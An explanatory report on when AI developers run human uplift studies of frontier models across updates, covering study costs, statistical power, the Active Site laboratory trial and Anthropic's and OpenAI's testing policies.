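# When to Run Uplift Studies of AI Models: Triggers and Timing Across Model Updates

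## What is an uplift study, and why is its timing a problem?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model improves people's ability to carry out a task. Researchers give two groups of volunteers the same task. One group may use the model, while the other has ordinary resources, usually the internet with AI tools blocked. In AI safety, the task stands in for a step towards a serious harm. For example, growing cells and producing a harmless virus requires some of the laboratory skills needed to make biological weapons. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, use these studies to help decide how heavily to guard a model.

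Uplift is the gap between the two groups. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 18% succeed with it, the uplift is 8 percentage points or, as a ratio, 1.8. The two measures can give very different impressions: a rise from 1% to 5% is only 4 points but a ratio of 5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio, which they write as U = HAI / H, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and U is infinite. They treat that result as a warning that the model lets people do something they could not do before. In a small study, it may also be luck. If the true success rate without the model is 10%, a control group of eight people will have no successes 43% of the time.

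Some studies report odds instead. In the example, the odds of success rise from 10:90 to 18:82, an odds ratio of almost 2. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. This does not mean that 4.7 times as many of them succeeded.

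Chance matters a good deal at these sizes. With 100 people in each group, 10 successes against 18 fits anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 17 points. A study would need nearly 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gap. Most have been far smaller: the comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes one laboratory study with 8 participants and another with 10. (CBRN is the usual abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

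The word "uplift" also has several meanings. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organizations apply it to any gain in human performance and others only to help in causing real-world harm, while OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. This report uses it only for changes in people's performance. Some studies called "uplift studies" find no uplift.

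### What only a study with people can show

Developers have cheaper ways to examine a model. An automated test, or benchmark, runs a fixed set of questions or scripted tasks on the model, without human participants. Anyone with access can repeat it on the next version and compare the scores. In red-teaming, experts probe the model interactively, often posing as attackers, to see what dangerous help they can get and whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, classes both methods as evaluations of the model itself, while it classes controlled studies as evaluations of the model's effect on people.

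Red-teaming also involves people, but a red-team exercise typically ends once the model produces the harmful material. It doesn't test whether a novice could understand that material, notice the mistakes in it and act on it, or whether the same novice could have found it with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues make both criticisms, and propose that uplift studies include a third condition in which the model works alone. Comparing all three conditions shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

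The third condition can produce surprising results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. An automated test would therefore have overstated what these novices could get out of the model, though not necessarily what a more practised user could.

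Laboratory work adds a further obstacle because people must physically carry out what the model explains. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In it, 5.2% of novices with models completed the core laboratory sequence, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The gap between this result and the 4.16 can't be attributed to the laboratory setting alone, because the tasks, participants and measures of success also differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates directly across written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

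Uplift also depends on who receives it. A lone novice mostly gains information and help with troubleshooting. A state weapons programme already has the expertise, so the relative gain may be smaller, though a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. The choice of outcome matters too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) offers one possible definition for a low-skilled actor with little money: the ability to finish the protocol with poor reagents and no new equipment.

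All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. This takes good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training in an automated test, and in an uplift study it also depends on the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists several factors that affect the result: how well participants use AI, whether they can check one model against another, what software surrounds the model, and whether it refuses their questions. A study designed to measure the most a model could contribute may therefore train its participants and give them a version without safeguards. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and readers cannot easily detect this from the final figure.

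### From a capability threshold to safeguards

Developers use capability thresholds to connect these measurements to decisions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The large developers have settled on roughly the same threshold for biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a model meets it if the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

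That is a statement about uplift, but it leaves two large matters to judgment. The developers give no number for "significantly", and the result depends on what the model is compared with. Each new model may seem to add little compared with current tools, because those tools keep improving too. Some developers therefore use the online resources of a fixed year as the comparison, which avoids that problem but becomes less realistic over time.

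Few models go straight to an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a rough sequence, though in practice the steps may overlap:

- The developer compares the new model with an earlier one on automated tests, which takes days. If the new model is weaker than one already judged safe, or similar to one whose safeguards will carry over, the assessment can stop there.
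- If not, the developer looks for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
- If no bottleneck clearly remains, the developer may simulate a large part of the threat with human participants. This is where an uplift study usually comes in.

The early steps work best for ruling out danger. If a model fails badly at something every attacker would need, it is probably not dangerous in that way. Passing removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. When the accumulated evidence suggests that a model has reached the threshold, or the developer can no longer rule that out, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

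### What counts as an update

A developer can change a model in several ways, and they do not all bear on uplift equally.

The largest change is a new training run, in which the developer trains a model from scratch on a vast body of data. It is also the easiest change to see coming, because it is expensive and usually planned long ahead. Most updates come from post-training, meaning further training of an existing model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Post-training can change a model slightly, or it can turn one that answers questions into one that works through long projects alone. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for developers and regulators, therefore lists both next-generation models and models substantially improved by new reinforcement learning among the systems that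 need fresh reporting.

Distilled versions are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. A distilled model is usually weaker than the larger model but cheaper to run, and it may outperform the older small model it replaces. Whether it counts as an advance depends on which of the two the developer compares it with.

The hardest updates to classify leave the model's weights unchanged but give it new tools, such as search, code execution or specialist biology software. The guide to internal risk reports counts a single new tool or an edited system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives) as a minor change. That seems right for a calendar or a calculator, but less obviously right for software that designs proteins. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with biological tools may have capabilities that testing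 each separately would miss.

Version numbers are a poor guide to when a model's uplift has changed. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study, interviewed by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, described a model that began to refuse far more requests while keeping the same name. What people can do with a model may also grow without an update, as users find better prompts and outside programmers build better software for it.

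### Months of study, weeks between releases

Timing is a problem because a large uplift study can take months to plan, run and analyse, while developers keep releasing new models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that four frontier laboratories released major models in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other.

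A single developer's main releases come more slowly than that. *Think Fast* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to May 2025 and its successors to August, November, February and April, two or three months apart. A careful trial still takes longer than the gap between releases. Hong and colleagues began their laboratory work in June 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released three newer versions of Opus.

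An automated test can be run again when the model changes. An uplift study needs new participants, because the old ones have practised the task, and the new group may differ from the old in ways unrelated to the model. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that people grow more used to AI in as little as six months, which alone would change how they perform. Sometimes a new model is released before the study is over. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection by Zhang and colleagues, who added it to the models on offer. Only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results. If it had been much stronger than the other models, the study would have mixed results from two different situations, before and after its release.

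Someone therefore has to decide which models get a study and which rely on evidence from an earlier one. There are three basic answers.

One option is to run an uplift study on every update, so that each version has its own evidence from human participants and nobody has to judge in advance which changes matter.

Another approach is to study a model after a large advance. The guide to internal risk reports favors this approach because uplift studies take too much time to repeat for every minor update. The developer needs a reference model, which is the earlier version it measures progress against, and a trigger, which is a condition that calls for a fuller assessment once the new model meets it. The trigger might be a certain rise in benchmark scores or a new ability.

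The remaining answer is to run studies on a fixed schedule, regardless of the models' measured progress. Luca Righetti of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposes this in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026). Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year, and more often later on. Each trial would cover several models, and automated tests would cover the releases in between.

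## Why are uplift studies not run for every update?

Uplift studies are not run for every update mainly because a good study takes so much work. The best-documented example is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. A small team spent more than a year on it, and the main result still did not show whether the models had helped a little or not at all.

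### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August.

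Staff set goals and left the participants to work out how to reach them. Someone told to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, for example, had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, and their P value of 0.759 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four. The AI group's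 success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to a rate about two and a half times as high.

The results for single tasks, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026) sets out alongside the main one, look a little better for the models:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | P value |
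|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

The cell culture task comes closest to a clear effect. People with models finished it about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, against 63% of the others (P = 0.025). This comparison deserves some caution because it excludes people who stopped attending, and because Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

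The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test. The evidence isn't proof, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

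Forecasters had expected far higher success rates. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them, and the median forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 2026). The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, came closest at 8% and 16%, though they too expected models to double the success rate. The trial's planners had chosen the number of participants by assuming higher rates than the median forecast, 19% without models and 40% with them.

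Part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In the cloning task, people with models made their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Participants also didn't use all the help available, and about 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

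This matters for updates because a later model can give better advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reanalysed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the 2025 models made frequent errors, including the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This improvement removes one of the reasons for the 2025 result, so that result is poor evidence about current models. But better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work, and a reanalysis of transcripts can't show how many novices would now succeed.

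### A year's work for one result

The trial cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, says in METR's account that it took four people's dedicated work for over a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants before the eight weeks could begin. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than staffing. Righetti compares the trial with two well-known biology benchmarks, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark, unlike a trial, though models now outscore experts on most benchmarks. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than funds, especially people who can manage a trial's daily operation, but expects later trials to go faster now that a team has done one.

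Uplift studies take too long to run for every update. Righetti puts the usual gap between the end of training and the planned release at a few days to a few weeks, which is less time than the laboratory sessions alone take. If each trial took a year, a developer with a main release every two or three months would need four to six teams working in parallel, before counting any smaller updates. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to become standard practice, but they warn that repeating full studies too often could bring evaluation to a halt.

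### What shorter trials leave out

A developer can save most of that time by running the trial outside the laboratory. Amazon did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, where non-experts wrote attack plans and specialists graded them. The participants had some relevant education, typically at least one college course, but no degree in the subject. Each received a description of a fictional attacker's life story, motives, weapon and target, and planned the remaining steps.

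One of the study's three groups planned for a day with only the internet, and another planned for a day with the model. The third worked without the model on the first day and revised the same plan with it on the second. This let Amazon measure separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. Specialists who did not know which group had written each plan scored each step for accuracy and completeness, and estimated its chance of success. They rated some plans written with the model's help as comparable to expert instruction, but Amazon confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

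An earlier RAND exercise, using models from summer 2023, had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams without one (P = 0.64). With so few teams, it was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

Zhang and colleagues used an intermediate approach. Their tasks were biology problems with known answers, so nobody had to judge whether a plan looked convincing. Ten people without a science background worked through many questions over two months, alternately with and without models. Another 47, who could program, usually did one long task each. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, but accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. On three of the four tests with expert scores available, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet.

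These results don't contradict the Active Site trial, because a novice answering a question needs one correct answer, while a single bad step in the laboratory can ruin weeks of work. An expert grading a plan may also miss a mistake that would be obvious as soon as someone tried the procedure. In the cloning task, for example, a plan that names specific DNA fragments may look more complete than a vague one, even if the fragments are wrong.

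Besides being faster, written trials can cover parts of an attack that no laboratory trial could ethically include. Amazon's participants had to plan how to get materials, deploy the weapon and avoid detection. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning and used a virus that is easier to make than influenza. It also kept the tasks separate, so no participant carried one product through the whole process. The low success rates in its trial therefore don't show how many novices could complete a real project, with or without AI.

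For a developer deciding about an update, a short trial is useful mainly as a warning. A clear gain on paper is a reason to look further. The lack of a gain is somewhat reassuring if the participants used the model well and there were enough of them, but it is hard to get enough participants.

### Why small updates rarely show up

Suppose that 10% of novices succeed with the current model and that an update would raise this to 15%. The number of people needed in each group to detect the change is roughly

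n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's "power") and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Putting in 0.10 and 0.15 gives 683, or about 690 with the usual refinements. Two groups of that size would need nine times as many people as the Active Site trial.

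Small updates are expensive to study because the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of participants needed.

A trial the size of Active Site's, with 76 people per group and 6.6% succeeding without a model, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raises success to about 23%, a gap of 16 points. Testing only for an improvement, as Hong and colleagues did, lowers that gap to about 14 points. It also means that detecting a small update's rise from 10% to 15% takes about 540 people per group instead of 690. With 76 people per group, most studies would miss that rise, because it would be significant only about 15% of the time, or 24% with the one-sided test.

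Comparing separate trials requires even more participants. If a developer studied the old model last year and the new one this year, each with its own control group, chance would affect the results of all four groups. Detecting the same 5-point rise would then take more than 1,000 people in each group.

Large effects can be detected with far fewer participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning a study around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They also recommend 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Even at that stricter standard, detecting a fivefold increase from a base of 6.6% takes fewer than 60 people per group. Active Site's trial was large enough for this purpose, and its interval has an upper limit of 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift for the novices and models it tested. But telling a twofold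 uplift from a threefold one would take nearly 500 people per group.

How many people a trial needs depends largely on how large an effect matters. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial with about 50 people per group could detect that difference in success rates. But the forecasters expected only 7% of participants to succeed with models in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Distinguishing even the 2030 figure from the 2025 control group's result would take about 650 people per group. These forecasts may well be too low, because they predate the evidence that newer models give better advice.

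A trial needs fewer participants if it measures a more common outcome. If a model doubles the odds of success, detecting this takes about 400 people per group for an outcome as rare as completing the full core sequence, but only about 140 for one as common as succeeding at cell culture. However, the more common outcome is less relevant to whether novices could produce a virus. A model might help them a great deal with cell culture but not with cloning, and they would need to do both.

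*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and argues that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power altogether. After trying their protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that a detailed description of how people used the AI would be more useful than a yes-or-no result. This has some merit, because the Active Site transcripts have been very informative about why the models failed. But a developer whose policy depends on whether a model "significantly" helps novices needs some estimate of how much it helps, which a description of a few people's behaviour can't provide.

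The most dangerous mistake would be to treat a study that found no uplift as proof that an update is safe. To support a claim of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state beforehand how much uplift they would tolerate and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. A small study will often fail this test, as it should when it has too little data to support the claim.

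### When the model changes during the trial

Some problems would remain even with more participants. In July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was under way, Paskov and colleagues, including the trial's first author, Shen Zhou Hong, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running one. They describe nine difficulties, most of them familiar from trials in medicine or economics. They classed only one as having little or no precedent elsewhere: the AI system under study can change partway through without the researchers knowing.

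Unlike the pill in a drug trial, an AI model may change during a study, because the company can alter it at any time. If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, the trial no longer measures one treatment. If everyone gets the change on the same day, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result describes a changing service over a few months and can't be attributed to any one version. A longer trial, such as an eight-week study, is more realistic but runs a greater risk of both problems.

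The researchers' main remedy is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version, or snapshot, of the model until the study ends. That should be easy for a developer studying its own model, but outside researchers depend on the company's cooperation. A snapshot makes the results cleaner but doesn't reduce the delay, so users may already have moved to a newer model by the time the results are available.

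It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI. One interviewee pointed out that people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and network it provided, and only four people in its control group later admitted to occasional use. Blocking AI gets harder as companies build it into search engines and other ordinary software. Comparison with a group that has no AI also becomes less realistic as fewer people work without it.

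Small sample sizes were also a problem across the field. The 16 studies that the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000, so few could have detected a 5-point change in a rare outcome. One interviewee suggested using staged releases, in which some customers get a new model before others, as ready-made experiments. This could work well for office tasks or programming, but it is much less useful for biological weapons, because ordinary customers are not attempting the relevant tasks and nobody could ask them to.

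### Adding models to a trial already under way

In reply to the argument from cost, Righetti says that most of a trial's expense is fixed, and that once the participants are in place, giving them another model is straightforward. This is part of the case for regular trials that cover several models at once.

Active Site has shown that new models can be added during an uplift trial. Its participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, alongside the models they already had. Adding the models cost little, but the trial provided little evidence about them because GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Participants could also switch between models, so the result measures the combined uplift from all of them.

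That number is more useful for many purposes, because a real attacker could also use several models and a government wants to know what novices can do with the best AI available. But a developer deciding whether its own update needs stronger safeguards has to know the effect of that update alone. Measuring this requires a separate group of participants for each model, with payment, bench space and materials for the full eight weeks. Sharing one control group among several models saves some of these resources, but detecting the difference between an old model and a slightly better one still takes about 690 people per model.

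## What do developers' policies say about when to test?

Most large developers have published policies on when they will test a model for dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework, the companies promise an assessment, but neither document ever requires an uplift study. The companies can complete the assessment with automated tests, expert advice and a written argument. OpenAI mentions laboratory studies only as an example of what it might do if it wants more evidence.

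The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The wording still matters outside the companies because such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

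The reference model a developer uses to decide whether a new model needs testing is different from its baseline for measuring uplift, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests, for its threshold on novel weapons, a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These dates don't affect which updates get tested.

### Anthropic's first schedule

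Anthropic's original policy had the most exact timetable. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute" and also every three months. A model with a 4x jump performs roughly as well as its predecessor would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times as much computation. Such a jump could occur in the middle of a training run. The three-month condition was meant to catch progress from fine-tuning and new tools.

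Anthropic combined the 4x interval with a safety margin. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a gap of 6x in effective compute between the warning level and the real threshold. A model that falls just short of the warning level in one round of tests may have advanced by almost 4x by the next, which still leaves a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) before the threshold. Anthropic could then finish its tests without having to stop training first.

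The arithmetic only works if the developer can tell how far a test result is from the threshold. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the figure from version 2.0 of the policy.

Anthropic allowed itself to start a scheduled round of tests with something simple, such as a multiple-choice test, and to go further only if the model did well. An uplift study would come late in such a sequence, if at all, and the testing schedule doesn't require one.

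### "Notably more capable"

In October 2024, version 2.0 introduced a two-step process, which versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment, to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model counted as notably more capable if it met either of these conditions:

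- It did notably better on automated tests in the areas of concern, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompting and better software around the model, had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the six months by the calendar because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. It had doubled the interval from three months to give its teams time for better tests. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" if a model met neither condition and the officer didn't order an assessment.

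That last rule is the clearest statement in any of these policies of what a developer may skip. Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed a model in January. If it had released a version in March with a gain of 2x, it would not have had to run further tests. If another version in May had brought the total gain since January to 4x, that version would have needed a comprehensive assessment, because the January model was still the reference. If the total gain had stayed below 4x, Anthropic would still have had to do an assessment in July, because six months would have passed.

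In practice, the six-month condition may have mattered more than the 4x compute condition. Anthropic's current policy includes a hypothetical example in which training computation and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At that rate, a 4x gain would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would apply first. Progress isn't that smooth, though, and the compute condition was best suited to cases where a new training run brings a 4x gain at once. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's first large training run, and described how to include later improvements as an open research question. Most updates come from post-training, so the six-month condition was more dependable for them.

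Once a model did qualify, Anthropic had to do four things:

- It had to identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the model, including the steps where attackers would get stuck without help.
- It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- It had to try to draw out the model's full ability, using a version without safety training and the resources of a realistic attacker.
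- It had to forecast, informally, whether further training and better techniques would change the results before the next round.

None of this required human participants. Anthropic had to provide "strong evidence", which could have included an uplift study or a set of automated tests that the model clearly failed. The timetable also made a large study impractical. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model qualifying, while the laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks.

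Under its burden of proof, Anthropic could also act without a study. If it couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. A developer in that position can spend a year measuring how much the model helps novices, or it can add the stronger safeguards now. Adding them is more cautious and often quicker. Anthropic expected this, and noted that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

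The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before deploying the model, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

### Risk Reports instead of a number

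Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the definition of an advance as 4x or six months of improvements. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the safeguards in place. Unlike system cards, which describe a new model and its test results, Risk Reports don't come out with each release.

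Four smaller revisions followed, the latest in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each Risk Report has a coverage date up to 30 days before publication and includes every model in public use on that date. A small update that stays in use is therefore eventually covered, however little it adds. But a model released the day after a coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months, one until that report is published and six more until the next. Anthropic can also analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping.

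If Anthropic publicly deploys a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than the reference models, its policy calls for a separate analysis without waiting for the next report. The policy leaves that determination to Anthropic, without giving a number for "significantly" or naming a test that would settle the question. Under version 2.2, someone with access to Anthropic's figures could have checked whether a model had passed 4x, but the current wording provides no such threshold.

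Anthropic has also changed which earlier models it compares a new model with. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, these were the models in the most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.3, they are all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or some other document. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in January, releases a better model in March with its own analysis in a system card, and releases a third model in May. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have compared the May model with the models in the January report. Under version 3.3, it also has to compare it with the March model, so a series of moderate improvements is less likely to add up to a "significant" one.

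The rule for models that only Anthropic's staff use is narrower still. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In version 3.4, this applies only to risks from misaligned AI and from automated research, not to chemical or biological weapons. This makes some sense, because a malicious outsider can't use an internal model unless someone steals it or gives them access. But it means a large gain in biological ability needn't trigger a published analysis until the model's public release.

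Anthropic's policy leaves the content of an assessment as open as its timing. For each model an assessment covers, Anthropic promises "capability and alignment evaluations" and their results, but it doesn't list the tests. It says it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The evaluations could include an uplift study, but the policy doesn't require one.

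Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. An outside review of a report is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A sharp rise in biological uplift would not by itself require one. Anthropic also commissions an outside check roughly once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but this doesn't examine whether its conclusions about risk were right.

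The trigger for a new study of novices may matter less once safeguards are in place. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the company plans to maintain the corresponding safeguards regardless of what the next model can do. If those safeguards are already in place, another study of novices is unlikely to change what Anthropic does unless it shows that they are too weak or no longer needed.

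The higher threshold is about weapons nobody has made before. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The decision about this threshold is the one that still depends on evidence about uplift, and it is also the hardest to study. The Active Site trial couldn't test it because the participants were undergraduates. A suitable study would need scarce, expensive participants and a safe substitute for designing a new weapon.

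### OpenAI's "deep dives"

OpenAI decides what to test mainly by how close a model might be to danger, and not by how far it has advanced since the last assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a report on its safeguards. It gives four examples:

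- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any AI agent, including an important one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI systems can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features, if this makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
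- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and announced a rewrite in August 2026, so the 2025 text shows how the company has approached the problem but may not reflect what it will do next.

The third example covers new tools, such as specialist biology software, which a rule based only on training could miss. But OpenAI has to decide whether the new feature is significant and whether the old report still applies.

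The rule for incremental updates is harder to apply. OpenAI must run its automated tests of dangerous capabilities on every covered model, but an incremental update is covered only if its gains are unexpectedly significant. Someone therefore has to notice the gains before the tests that would measure them are required. The first sign would probably come from ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as coding or science, but a model can improve at troubleshooting laboratory work without improving much on those benchmarks.

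Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" also excludes a large gain that OpenAI had planned for. The general rule should still cover such an update if it might cross a threshold, so this is probably loose drafting and not a real exemption. But an employee deciding whether to test a small update would have to interpret "plausible chance" and "unexpectedly significant", neither of which is defined numerically. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, settles doubtful cases.

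A footnote sets the default for derived models. If OpenAI has determined that a model is below the "High" threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. This default is sensible for a smaller copy of a weak model but riskier for a model that has had heavy reinforcement learning.

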